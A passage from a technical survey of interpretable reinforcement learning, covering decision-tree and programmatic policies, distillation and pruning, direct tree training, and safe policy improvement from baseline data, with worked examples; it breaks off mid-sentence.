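A tree can only compare variables with thresholds. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) instead let the policy be a short program whose general shape a person specifies in advance. They tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using a template of if-then rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that sets an action from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

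The method searches for programs whose actions are close to a trained network's, and continues as long as the measured return improves. As in DAgger, it keeps adding states that the current program reaches and uses the network's action in each as the correct one. Without this step, no program completed a lap on either training track within the twelve hours allowed.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer could read this in a minute and ask whether such a narrow band around the centre makes sense. On the easier track, programs without such a condition were only 0.04 seconds per lap slower.

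The programs drove more slowly than the network, taking 1:01.56 against 0:54.27 on the easier track and 2:38.87 against 1:49.66 on the harder one. But they steered more smoothly, and they finished four tracks they had not trained on, while the network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues took this as evidence that programs transfer better to new situations.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred to new tracks because they drove slowly. They retrained networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track. Training was unreliable, with only 13 of 30 attempts succeeding on the easier track and four of 15 on the harder one. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76 per cent completed one of its two unseen test tracks and 69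 per cent completed the other. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its test tracks. Much of the apparent advantage of programs therefore seems to come from cautious driving, which a change in the reward can also produce.

### Distillation and pruning since 2025

More recently, Kohler and colleagues tested copying on a wider range of tasks and with stricter limits on size, distilling trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear rules and small networks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger wherever they compared the two. On simple control tasks the small policies nearly always matched the original networks, but on simulated robots and Atari games the average small policy fell short even with the best copying method. None of the small policies could solve the Atari game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables.

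The table below gives results for individual tasks. The first three rows are from *DiPRL*, in which Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) ran VIPER with trees at most six tests deep, which allows up to 64 leaves. The other rows are from Ringer and Tokic, who fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to data from the teacher.

| Task | Most leaves allowed | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 64 | 500 | 500 |
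| LunarLander | 64 | 283 | 164 |
| DoorKey | 64 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| LunarLander | 1,024 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 1,024 | 355 | 355 |
| Walker2d | 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The HalfCheetah tree kept only 56 per cent of its teacher's return, while the 2018 tree kept 96 per cent. The newer tree had about a fifth as many leaves, and its teacher scored more than twice as high as the 2018 network. A better teacher may act in ways that a small tree cannot represent, a limit of imitation that Xiong and colleagues also point out. A tree can also outscore its teacher, as in the second LunarLander row. Ringer and Tokic suggest that this teacher was overfitted and that simplifying it helped.

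*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes that imitate a heating controller. Given enough nodes, trees grown one part at a time came closer to the controller's reward than full trees with the same number of nodes.

Another option is to copy the teacher into a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic's main pruning method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node, and tries removing a batch of the least visited nodes. If the return drops too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, so that it rejects only the removals that cause the drop. On cart-pole, one such step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

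The test for "too far" compares each tree mainly with the one before it, so small losses can add up. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, each step may lose up to 5 per cent of that, and the user sets an overall floor of 70 per cent. Six accepted steps could then lower the return to 140.

On the continuous version of LunarLander, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32. The spread around these averages was between 91 and 165 points. If that is the spread across single episodes, an average over 100 episodes would be uncertain by about 9 to 17 points, which is as much as a 5 per cent tolerance would allow a step to lose. Some cuts may therefore have been accepted by chance.

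Pruning by visits is also risky for safety, because a good policy rarely uses the branches that handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the return, so they measure the return after each cut. But if an emergency occurs in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 100 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The branch would then have no visits, and removing it would not change the measured return.

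### What carries over from the teacher

A tree that differs from its teacher in a few states can reach situations that the teacher never would, so evidence about one does not apply to the other. In toy Pong, the network and the 31-node tree both scored a perfect 250, averaged over 50 games, but Bastani and colleagues' verifier found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball. The network did not have this fault. Verma and colleagues describe the same problem in their search for programs, where a candidate program may steer into a wall even though the network it imitates does not.

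High agreement gives surprisingly little assurance. Farooq and Iqbal wanted to go in the other direction, verifying trees in order to learn about the networks that fly the drones. If a tree and a network disagree in a fraction ε of states, and an episode has H steps, their bound on the network's probability of failure is

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

The drones' trees agreed with the networks in 97.9 per cent of cases, and episodes lasted up to 200 steps. The added term is then 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the added risk below 1 per cent, the trees and networks would have to agree in more than 99.995 per cent of cases.

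The measured differences were much smaller. The networks had a collision in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 simulated episodes, compared with the 0.3 per cent the verifier had calculated for the trees. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to each other, which helps to explain why the figures are so similar. The gap was 4.4 percentage points for capturing all the targets, a task that depended more on coordination. These results are reassuring about the drones in that simulation, but obtaining them required testing the networks again, which the transfer was meant to avoid.

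A tree that replaces its teacher therefore needs its own tests and proofs, and so does every pruned version of it, unless the pruning provably changes no action. Ringer and Tokic's method includes one such pruning step. When two neighbouring leaves hold the same action, it merges them and deletes the split above them. The smaller tree takes the same action as before in every state, so anything proved about the larger tree still holds.

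## Training the tree directly and what its small size costs

A tree copied from a network has to be tested again anyway, so there is less reason to start from a network. We can instead train the tree directly to maximize its own return. This is harder, but it allows a strategy that suits a small tree, even one that training a network would never produce.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze, where one move in ten takes it into the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average but needs a tree with at least four levels of tests. The best tree with two levels averages 13.3 steps. It routes the robot around a staircase-shaped corner, where the right move changes from cell to cell, and gives poor moves if the robot slips into that corner.

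A two-level tree that imitates the best policy can't make this compromise. It has at most three tests and may use some of them to reproduce the teacher's moves on the staircase. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Vos and Verwer found this kind of waste on a 12-by-12 version of Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. VIPER's weights don't prevent it because they measure how much the teacher's choice of action matters in a state, not whether a small tree's policy needs to visit that state.

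### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work for a threshold test, because the action either stays the same or changes abruptly as the threshold moves. Suppose the test is "pole angular velocity > 0" and the velocity is 0.015. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.001 leaves the state on the "yes" branch, so the action stays the same and the gradient is zero. When the threshold reaches 0.015, the action changes and there is no gradient. Choosing which variable to test is no easier, because there is no intermediate step between testing the velocity and testing the angle.

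Silva and colleagues get round this by training a soft tree. Each node takes a weighted sum of all the state variables and passes it through a smooth curve:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \phi)}}$$

Here β holds the weights, φ is the threshold and α sets the steepness of the curve. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that gives one branch's share of the state, and the other branch gets the rest. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree outputs the average of these probabilities, weighted by the share that reaches each leaf. Every parameter has a gradient, so PPO can train the tree as if it were a neural network.

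A soft tree is not much easier to read than a network, so it has to be hardened after training. Each node keeps only the variable with the largest weight, each test becomes a yes or no, and each leaf keeps its most probable action. This can change what the policy does. Suppose a trained node gives a weight of 0.6 to the angular velocity and 0.5 to the angle, with a threshold of zero. In the questionnaire's cart-pole state, with an angular velocity of 0.1 and an angle of −0.2, the sum is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the soft node leans towards pushing left. Hardening drops the angle and leaves only the positive velocity term, so the tree pushes right.

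In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues measured the loss in performance on five control tasks. The table gives average returns over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. SYMPOL is their own method.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | SYMPOL tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
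| Acrobot | −77 | −205 | −80 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −124 | −221 | −57 | 241 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | −4 | −10 | 94 | 95 |
| Pendulum (continuous) | −310 | −1,343 | −323 | −191 |

Hardened trees did even worse in Vos and Verwer's 2023 tests, performing no better than a random policy. Both groups were comparing soft trees with their own methods, which calls for some caution, but their results agree.

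### Keeping the splits hard

SYMPOL avoids the loss by never using a soft tree to choose actions. Each node tests a single variable and rounds the output of the curve to 0 or 1. The gradient calculation skips the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve. For a velocity of 0.015 and a threshold of 0, the curve gives 0.504 and the node outputs 1, but the gradient uses the curve's slope at that point, about 0.25, instead of the rounded output's slope, which is zero. The gradient is approximate because it comes from a smoother tree than the one that chooses actions, but the tree that people read is the same one that achieved the return in training.

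Hard trees are unstable to train because a change to a test near the root sends many states to different leaves. Marton and colleagues counter this by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarging the batches at the same rate. Their trees have at most seven levels of tests, or 255 nodes. After they remove paths that no state can take, 50.5 nodes remain on average.

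### How DTPO refits the whole tree

Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), the method that Vos and Verwer published in 2024, needs no gradient through the tree at all. It uses the gradient to work out what the tree's output should have been, then fits a new tree to those corrected outputs:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps, choosing actions at random according to its probabilities.
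3. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than a separate value network predicted.
4. For each step, use the gradient to raise the probability of an action with a positive advantage, or lower it if the advantage is negative. The adjusted probabilities are the targets.
5. Fit a regression tree, which predicts numbers instead of classes, from the visited states to the targets.
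6. Replace the old tree if the new one improves the loss on the same batch, which is only a weak form of caution.
7. Update the value network and return to step 2.

Every tenth round, DTPO also tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 rounds it returns the best of these copies.

In cart-pole, the tree could gain its first test as follows. It starts as a single leaf that pushes left or right with probability 0.5 each. Suppose pushing right has an advantage of 1 when the pole is swinging right. With Vos and Verwer's learning rate of 1, applied to each step separately, the target probability of pushing right rises to about 0.73. A left push with an advantage of −1 in a similar state gives the same target. When the pole is swinging left, the target falls to about 0.27. The test "pole angular velocity > 0" best separates the high targets from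 the low ones, so the leaf becomes the three-node tree of the earlier example.

A rise in an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.73 is an increase of 46 per cent, well beyond the 20 per cent at which PPO's objective stops rewarding further increases. DTPO makes only one update per batch, so PPO's limit never takes effect, and the policy can change a lot in a single round.

Refitting the whole tree lets DTPO replace a bad test near the root, which Conservative Q-Improvement cannot do. But the new tree reflects only the current batch, so Vos and Verwer need large batches to ensure that it doesn't "forget" earlier behaviour. Even a batch of 10,000 steps may contain no emergency, and the refitted tree then has no data for rebuilding the branch that handled emergencies.

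### The price of sixteen leaves

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. They trained each method three times. VIPER copied a Q-learning network, and they also trained a PPO network for comparison.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Q-learning network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367.10 | 493.75 | 305.57 | 492.62 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 444.02 | 413.62 | 599.08 | 517.10 |
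| Pendulum (two actions) | −207.49 | −628.49 | −153.76 | −149.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation3D | 0.00 | 49.30 | 0.00 | 53.20 |
| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

A tree can perform poorly because no tree of its size could do better, or because training failed to find a better one. Most of the large gaps in this table come from training. VIPER's 367.10 on cart-pole reflects a teacher that averaged only 305.57, and in Navigation3D its teacher had learned nothing useful. DTPO has no teacher and must learn from the reward directly. It did badly on the large Frozen Lake, where the only reward comes after many steps, and so did the PPO network.

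Keeping the tree small enough to read doesn't by itself explain the −628.49 on Pendulum, because VIPER's tree reached −207.49 with the same limit. In a separate experiment, Vos and Verwer took the best of six runs at each tree size and got close to the optimum on Pendulum with 16 leaves. Cart-pole needed four leaves and the smallest Frozen Lake needed eight. Swing-up, where the pole starts hanging below the cart, needed 64 according to the paper's text and 128 according to a figure caption.

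### Exact search with a known model

If a designer knows the environment's rules exactly, a program can search for the best tree of a given size and so show what the size limit alone costs. Vos and Verwer's 2023 method does this with integer programming. It builds on a standard way of writing a Markov decision process as a linear program. Let y_ik be the discounted number of times that the agent is in state i and takes action k, and let r_ik be the expected reward. The program maximises

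$$\sum_{i,k} y_{ik}\, r_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k y_{ik} = p_0(i) + \gamma \sum_{i',k} P_{i'ik}\, y_{i'k} \;\text{ for every state } i,$$

where p_0(i) is the probability of starting in state i and P_i'ik is the probability that action k leads from state i' to state i. The constraint makes the visits to each state match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states.

On its own, this linear program finds the best policy of any form. To restrict it to trees, Vos and Verwer add 0-or-1 variables that record which variable each node tests, which leaf each state ends in and which action each leaf holds. A state can then have visits only for the action in its leaf. A state that the policy never reaches has no visits and adds nothing to the total, so the solver, unlike imitation, has no reason to use a test on it.

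With at most seven decision nodes, the trees came close to the best possible return in 8 of 13 environments. In the other five, seven nodes may be too few, or the solver may have run out of time. According to Xiong and colleagues, the method can handle roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states, and on tic-tac-toe it took hours to outperform VIPER.

Their own method, SPOT, works in rounds. In each round, it holds the estimated value of every state fixed, finds the tree that does best when looking one step ahead, and recalculates the values for that tree. Fixing the values makes the states independent of one another, so the solver can compute each state's contribution separately. The guarantee is weaker, because Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum only if a tree of the chosen size can represent an optimal policy, and a small tree often cannot.

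In hour-long runs using trees with three levels of tests, SPOT did worse than the 2023 method on four of nine models. A second version started from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes. It reached a normalised return of 0.64 on the firewire model, against 0.05 for the older method after a full hour, but only 0.65 against 0.81 on the tiger-and-antelope game. SPOT's formula weights each state by how often the current tree visits it, but the experiments set every weight to 1, which may have hurt its results. A state that the tree never reaches then counts as much as one it visits constantly, which brings back the waste that direct training should avoid.

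Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPaynt, searches by elimination. Given a set of trees, it finds the best policy possible if each state could use any action that some tree in the set would give it. No tree in the set can earn a higher return than this policy, so dtPaynt discards the set if the policy does no better than the best tree found so far. Otherwise, a constraint solver checks whether a single tree in the set can produce the policy. If none can, dtPaynt splits the set in two and tries again.

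On 11 larger models, the 2023 method never found a better tree than dtPaynt at any depth. Both programs usually hit the 20-minute limit, so most of these trees have not been proved the best of their size. Some models need larger trees. One maze needs more than eight levels of tests, and dtPaynt's best tree for it scored only 0.76, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the optimum. dtPaynt did better when it started from an existing large tree and replaced one part at a time. For a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut the number of decision nodes this way from 236 to 22 and kept 99 per cent of the performance.

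### Giving up a fixed amount of return

Users of a fourth tool choose the permitted loss instead of the size. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, first compute an optimal policy and then look for a small tree whose value from the starting state differs from the optimum by at most ε:

$$|V^{\text{tree}}(s_0) - V^{*}(s_0)| \le \varepsilon$$

The tool drops states where the choice of action doesn't matter, for example because the policy never reaches them or every action there leads to the same result. It then fits a tree to the remaining states and prunes it. A model checker, a program that calculates exact values in the model, tests every candidate tree.

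In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, but it slides south on one move in ten. The earlier version of the tool, dtControl 2, represents the optimal policy as a tree with 33 nodes. Dropping irrelevant states reduces the tree to 21 nodes without making the policy perform any worse. With ε at 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the policy is simply to go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. This policy has a slightly higher risk of sliding into an obstacle on the way up.

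Small losses can add up in Ringer and Tokic's pruning. Kinská and colleagues instead compare every candidate with the optimum, so the total loss stays within ε however many nodes they remove. This guarantee depends on an accurate model, which Ringer and Tokic don't need.

With ε at 0.01, the trees had at most 15 nodes on 30 of the 38 test models, compared with 15 of the 38 when the tool allowed no loss. A single node was enough for 18 models. Some of the larger trees had included choices that made no difference. For one protocol that shares a resource among five processes, dtControl 2 built a tree with 171,373 nodes, although simple scheduling succeeds with probability 1.

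These single-node trees don't show everything the system will do. When the leaf names an action that isn't available in the current state, the controller picks an available one at random. The tolerance ε also matters for safety because it is an absolute margin. If the optimal policy fails once in 1,000 runs, an ε of 0.01 permits a failure rate of up to 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high.

### Making each test an action

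All these exact methods need a finite list of states and their transition probabilities. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead turns building a tree into a reinforcement-learning problem that a neural network can learn to solve. At the start of each step, the agent sees only a range for each state variable, which is 0 to 1 after rescaling. It can take an ordinary action or, for a small penalty, test a variable against a threshold. A test narrows that variable's range and leaves the environment unchanged. For example, if a variable is 0.23, testing it against 0.5 narrows its range to 0 to 0.5. After an ordinary action, the environment moves on and all the ranges reset.

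A policy that takes only these ranges as input, has no memory and never acts at random is a decision tree. The first test is the root, each resulting range is a node below it, and an ordinary action is a leaf. With the three-node cart-pole tree, the agent would test the angular velocity and then push at every step. Each test reduces the agent's reward, which gives it an incentive to keep the tree small. During training, a second network that estimates values can take the full state as input, because nobody needs to read that network afterwards.

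Topin and colleagues reported smaller trees and higher rewards than with imitation. But *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) reports that the approach failed on seven very easy problems. Each had 16 data points with two variables, and a tree with two levels of tests could classify them all correctly. In five runs on each problem, no version of the algorithm consistently found the best tree. Versions that calculated the values and the policy exactly did better, so the paper attributes much of the failure to the approximations that neural networks introduce.

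In a later paper, *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) give a more general explanation. They show that training a tree this way amounts to solving a partially observable problem, in which the agent must act without seeing the whole state. If the agent knows only that the pole is swinging right, the pole may be barely moving or about to fall, and the value of a push depends on how often each case occurs. Those frequencies depend on what the policy does elsewhere, so changing one leaf can alter the best action in another. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The best policy without memory for a partially observable problem may also need to choose actions at random, which a decision tree with one action per leaf cannot do.

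### When a small tree is enough

Small trees do well when the right action changes at a few thresholds on meaningful variables. Marton and colleagues found them especially suited to grid worlds, where each variable records which object occupies a cell. In one grid world, where the agent must get through a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.953 and the network scored 0.760.

Trees do worse when the right action depends on a combination of variables, as it often does in physical systems. If the rule is to push right whenever the sum of the angle and the angular velocity is positive, the boundary between the two actions is a slanted line, which a tree must approximate with steps. If that line is the diagonal of a square, a tree that divides the square into eight columns with two leaves each chooses the wrong action in about 3 per cent of the square. Reducing the error to 1 per cent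 takes 50 leaves instead of 16. When the sum includes more variables, the number of leaves grows much faster as the error shrinks.

How much a tree's small size reduces performance depends on the consequences of choosing the wrong action near a decision boundary. In cart-pole, pushing left and pushing right are almost equally good there, which helps explain why four leaves are enough. But a lander close to the ground may not have time to correct a wrong choice.

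Even on LunarLander, though, published scores don't isolate the effect of tree size. SYMPOL's trees had up to 128 leaves and averaged −57. Marton and colleagues also copied their network, which scored 241, into trees with up to 256 leaves, and these averaged −150. Hu and colleagues obtained 164 from VIPER trees with at most 64 leaves. If the two groups used the same version of the game, a tree limited to half as many leaves as SYMPOL's can score far higher, and much of SYMPOL's shortfall comes from its training.

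## Changing an existing policy without making it worse

A new policy usually replaces one that already works, such as a hand-tuned controller or a hospital's established practice. Good average performance in a simulator doesn't show that the replacement will match this baseline. To reduce this risk, some methods limit how far each update moves from the current policy. Others use data recorded under the baseline to check a change before anyone uses it.

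### Mixing in a little of a new policy

The textbook way to improve a policy is to calculate its Q-values and choose the action with the highest one in every state. With exact Q-values this never lowers the return, but with estimates it can. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) cites a bound showing that the return can drop by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the estimated values, which is 198 times the error at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

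A new policy can do harm even if its actions are better on average in the states the old policy visits. Suppose a revised cart-pole policy chooses better pushes in most places but worse ones near the end of the track. In 90 per cent of the states the old policy visits, the new push is better by 1, and in the other 10 per cent it is worse by 4, for an average gain of 0.5. But the new pushes carry the cart towards the end of the track more often. If the share of bad cases rises to 30 per cent, the average becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

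Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, adds only a small amount of the new policy π′ to the old policy π:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

At every step, the agent follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. "Conservative" here means staying close to the current policy. Let A be the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest such advantage or disadvantage in any single state. The change in return η is then at least

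$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where Kakade and Langford scale returns to lie between 0 and the highest reward for one step.

Small steps work because the possible harm shrinks faster than the gain. Until the agent first takes an action from the new policy, it visits only states that the old policy would have reached, where the average advantage is A. Only its later actions from the new policy can occur in unfamiliar states. This harm therefore requires at least two such actions, so for small α its probability is roughly proportional to α², while the gain is proportional to α.

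For example, if γ = 0.9, A = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, setting α to 1 per cent raises the return by at least 0.0017. When α exceeds about 1.6 per cent, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and at 5 per cent the bound allows a loss of up to 0.037.

These steps can be too small to be useful. Setting α to (1−γ)A/4R, where R is the highest reward for one step, guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. In cart-pole, where R is 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an advantage of 0.1 give an α of 0.00025. The agent would follow the new policy once in 4,000 steps, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) found that the method needed an impractical number of episodes to be safe even in a small grid world.

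The guarantee also depends on where episodes start. Kakade and Langford's algorithm restarts the agent in states that the designer chooses, usually spread widely so that the agent learns about rare situations. The guaranteed gain is an average over those restarts, so the return from the real starting states may still fall. If half the restarts are emergencies, a change that helps in emergencies and does slight harm elsewhere counts as an improvement, even if emergencies hardly ever happen. These restarts are possible in a simulator but not in a hospital, which can't return a patient to an earlier state.

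### What mixing does to a small tree

An eight-leaf tree divides the state space into eight boxes. If one such tree tests only the cart's position and velocity, and another tests only the pole's angle and angular velocity, every box of one overlaps every box of the other. A mixture of the two therefore has 64 regions, and the agent chooses at random wherever the trees disagree. Mixing in a third eight-leaf tree can raise the number to 512. A reader could instead treat the mixture as separate trees with a weighted random choice between them, which is manageable for two trees but not for the 101 trees in the mixture after 100 updates.

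Fitting one small tree to the mixture makes the policy readable again but can lose the guarantee. If each leaf holds a single action, a region where the mixture pushes left with probability 0.99 becomes a leaf that always pushes left, and the update disappears. If the leaves hold probabilities, eight of them must approximate up to 64 regions, so the tree's policy differs from the mixture that the bound covers. DTPO, which fits a new tree in every round, has no such guarantee.

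Changing the action in a single leaf can keep both the small tree and the guarantee. The policy stays the same everywhere else, and if the new action is at least as good as the old one in every state of that leaf, the return can't fall, even though the change takes full effect at once. This follows from the result behind VIPER's weights, that the gains and losses from single actions add up to the whole difference in return. The difficulty is that the condition must hold in every state, while Conservative Q-Improvement compares averages over a leaf's visits, which can mislead, as the cart-pole example above shows.

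### When no table can hold the values

Conservative policy iteration also needs accurate Q-values for essentially every state and action. A small grid world can store them in a table, but cart-pole has infinitely many states, so the learner must use a formula or network that shares information between states and makes errors. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, extend the guarantee to this situation by using estimates that are never too high. Each estimate f must satisfy

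$$f(s,a) \;\le\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s',a')\bigr],$$

where s′ is the next state and the current policy chooses a′. Applying the right-hand side again and again can only raise the figure, and it converges to the true Q-value, so f can't exceed that value. Among the estimates that meet this condition and are nowhere lower than the previous round's, the method takes the one farthest from the previous round's. It then mixes in the new policy, choosing the α that gives the best lower bound on the resulting return.

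The old policy's true return is unknown, so the method measures the guaranteed gain from the underestimate. If the true return is 80, the estimate is 70 and the guaranteed gain is 5, the new policy will return at least 75, which could still be 5 less than the old one. The method can also get stuck when no formula of the chosen type gives a better estimate. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as the trade-off for avoiding harmful updates.

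In tests on a stock-control problem and a 50-state chain, a version that switches fully to the new policy had the best average results, and the mixing version was competitive. For simulated robots, Eshwar and colleagues trained a neural network with a penalty for breaking the condition. Its estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, so in this setting the lower bound usually holds but isn't guaranteed.

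The theory covers any type of formula, including a fixed tree with one set of Q-values per leaf. With such a tree, mixing would change the probabilities in the leaves without adding regions. But the condition must hold in every state, so the worst state in a leaf would limit the estimate for the whole leaf. Large leaves make a tree easy to read, but they would also make the method more pessimistic.

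### Judging a new policy from old records

Hospitals can't test thousands of small changes on patients, but they have records of past treatment. Suppose one leaf of a clinical tree covers 100 patients with similar recorded conditions. Doctors gave treatment A to 60 of them, B to 30 and C to 10. The mean outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 for C, and the mean over all 100 patients was 0.51.

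One simple rule chooses the treatment with the best mean outcome among the k most common ones. For k = 1 it chooses A, which would lower the average to 0.4 if these means reflect the treatments' effects. For k = 2 it chooses B, and for k = 3 it chooses C. But C was used only ten times. If outcomes are either success or failure, nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent.

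Estimating the value of a longer sequence of treatments is harder. Off-policy evaluation often uses importance weights, which count a recorded episode more heavily if the new policy would be more likely to produce it than the baseline was:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{baseline}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The average of each return times its weight estimates the new policy's return. If a patient faces five decisions like the one in this leaf, and the new policy always gives the same treatment, the weights are as follows.

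| k | Treatment | Weight of a matching patient | Matching patients per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 13 | 7,776 |
| 2 | B | 412 | 243 |
| 3 | C | 100,000 | 1 |

Patients who received a different treatment at any step have a weight of zero, so the estimate for C depends on one patient in 100,000. A hospital with 1,000 records would most likely have no matching patient.

The calculation also needs a baseline that sometimes takes different actions in the same state. The three-node cart-pole tree always pushes right when the angular velocity is positive, so its records contain no examples of pushing left in those states. Records from a deployed decision tree are therefore little help in improving it unless the tree sometimes acts at random or people sometimes overrule it.

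Thomas and colleagues turn the weighted returns into a safety test. The user sets a minimum return, such as the baseline's, and a permitted error rate, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on its return. It outputs the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The test needs separate data because a search over many policies tends to find one that looks good by luck. If the algorithm tested two unsafe policies on the same data, the chance of accepting one could rise to 10 per cent.

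There are three versions of the bound. The first uses an inequality from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three researchers, that needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. In 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, it never overestimated the true mean, although the setting allowed errors in 5 per cent of trials. Because it is so conservative, it needs a lot of data before a new policy can be accepted. The second uses a t-test, which assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, and the third uses the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the distribution. Both need less data but can exceed the permitted error rate.

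Each round of improvement adds to the risk of accepting a policy below the floor. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the paper's bound on this risk over k rounds from twice the error rate to k times the error rate. Ten rounds at 5 per cent each could therefore have up to a 50 per cent chance of accepting at least one such policy. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the user would have to set the rate at 0.5 per cent per round. These figures assume that the environment stays the same, so a change in the patient population can invalidate them.

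### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

A test of the whole policy can reject a candidate because of a few poorly supported changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead restricts the individual changes. Its method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a minimum, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the best of the actions that meet the minimum.

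With a minimum count of 20 in the clinical leaf, C stays at 10 per cent and B gets the other 90 per cent. The estimated outcome is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63, compared with 0.51 under current practice. SPIBB would keep C at 10 per cent even if its mean outcome were 0.1. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It was even safer in their experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

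*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) presents Decision Points RL, a method that limits changes further. It recommends an action only if the action appears in the data often enough and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average in that state. States with at least one such action are called decision points. In all other states, the policy leaves the decision to the people or program already making it.

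With the same minimum of 20, only B qualifies in the clinical leaf, because C is too rare and A's outcome is below average. The method therefore always recommends B, with an estimated outcome of 0.60, slightly lower than SPIBB's 0.63. But a doctor can follow the rule "give B", whereas SPIBB would have the doctor give C to one patient in ten at random. With a minimum of 50, no treatment qualifies and the method defers.

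Deferring also makes evaluation easier, because a decision that the new policy leaves to the baseline contributes a factor of 1 to the importance weight. If only one of the five decisions changes to B, a matching patient has a weight of 3.3 instead of 412.

Decision Points RL doesn't require many records of every later state. Suppose 200 patients received a treatment and then spread out over 100 states, two to each. A method that treats every rarely visited state as unreliable may reject the treatment, even though 200 outcomes are available to judge it. Decision Points RL uses those outcomes directly. Unlike SPIBB, it also doesn't need the baseline's probabilities during training. When Sharma and colleagues gave SPIBB an estimate of those probabilities in a grid world, SPIBB's worst results got worse.

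Their guarantee is

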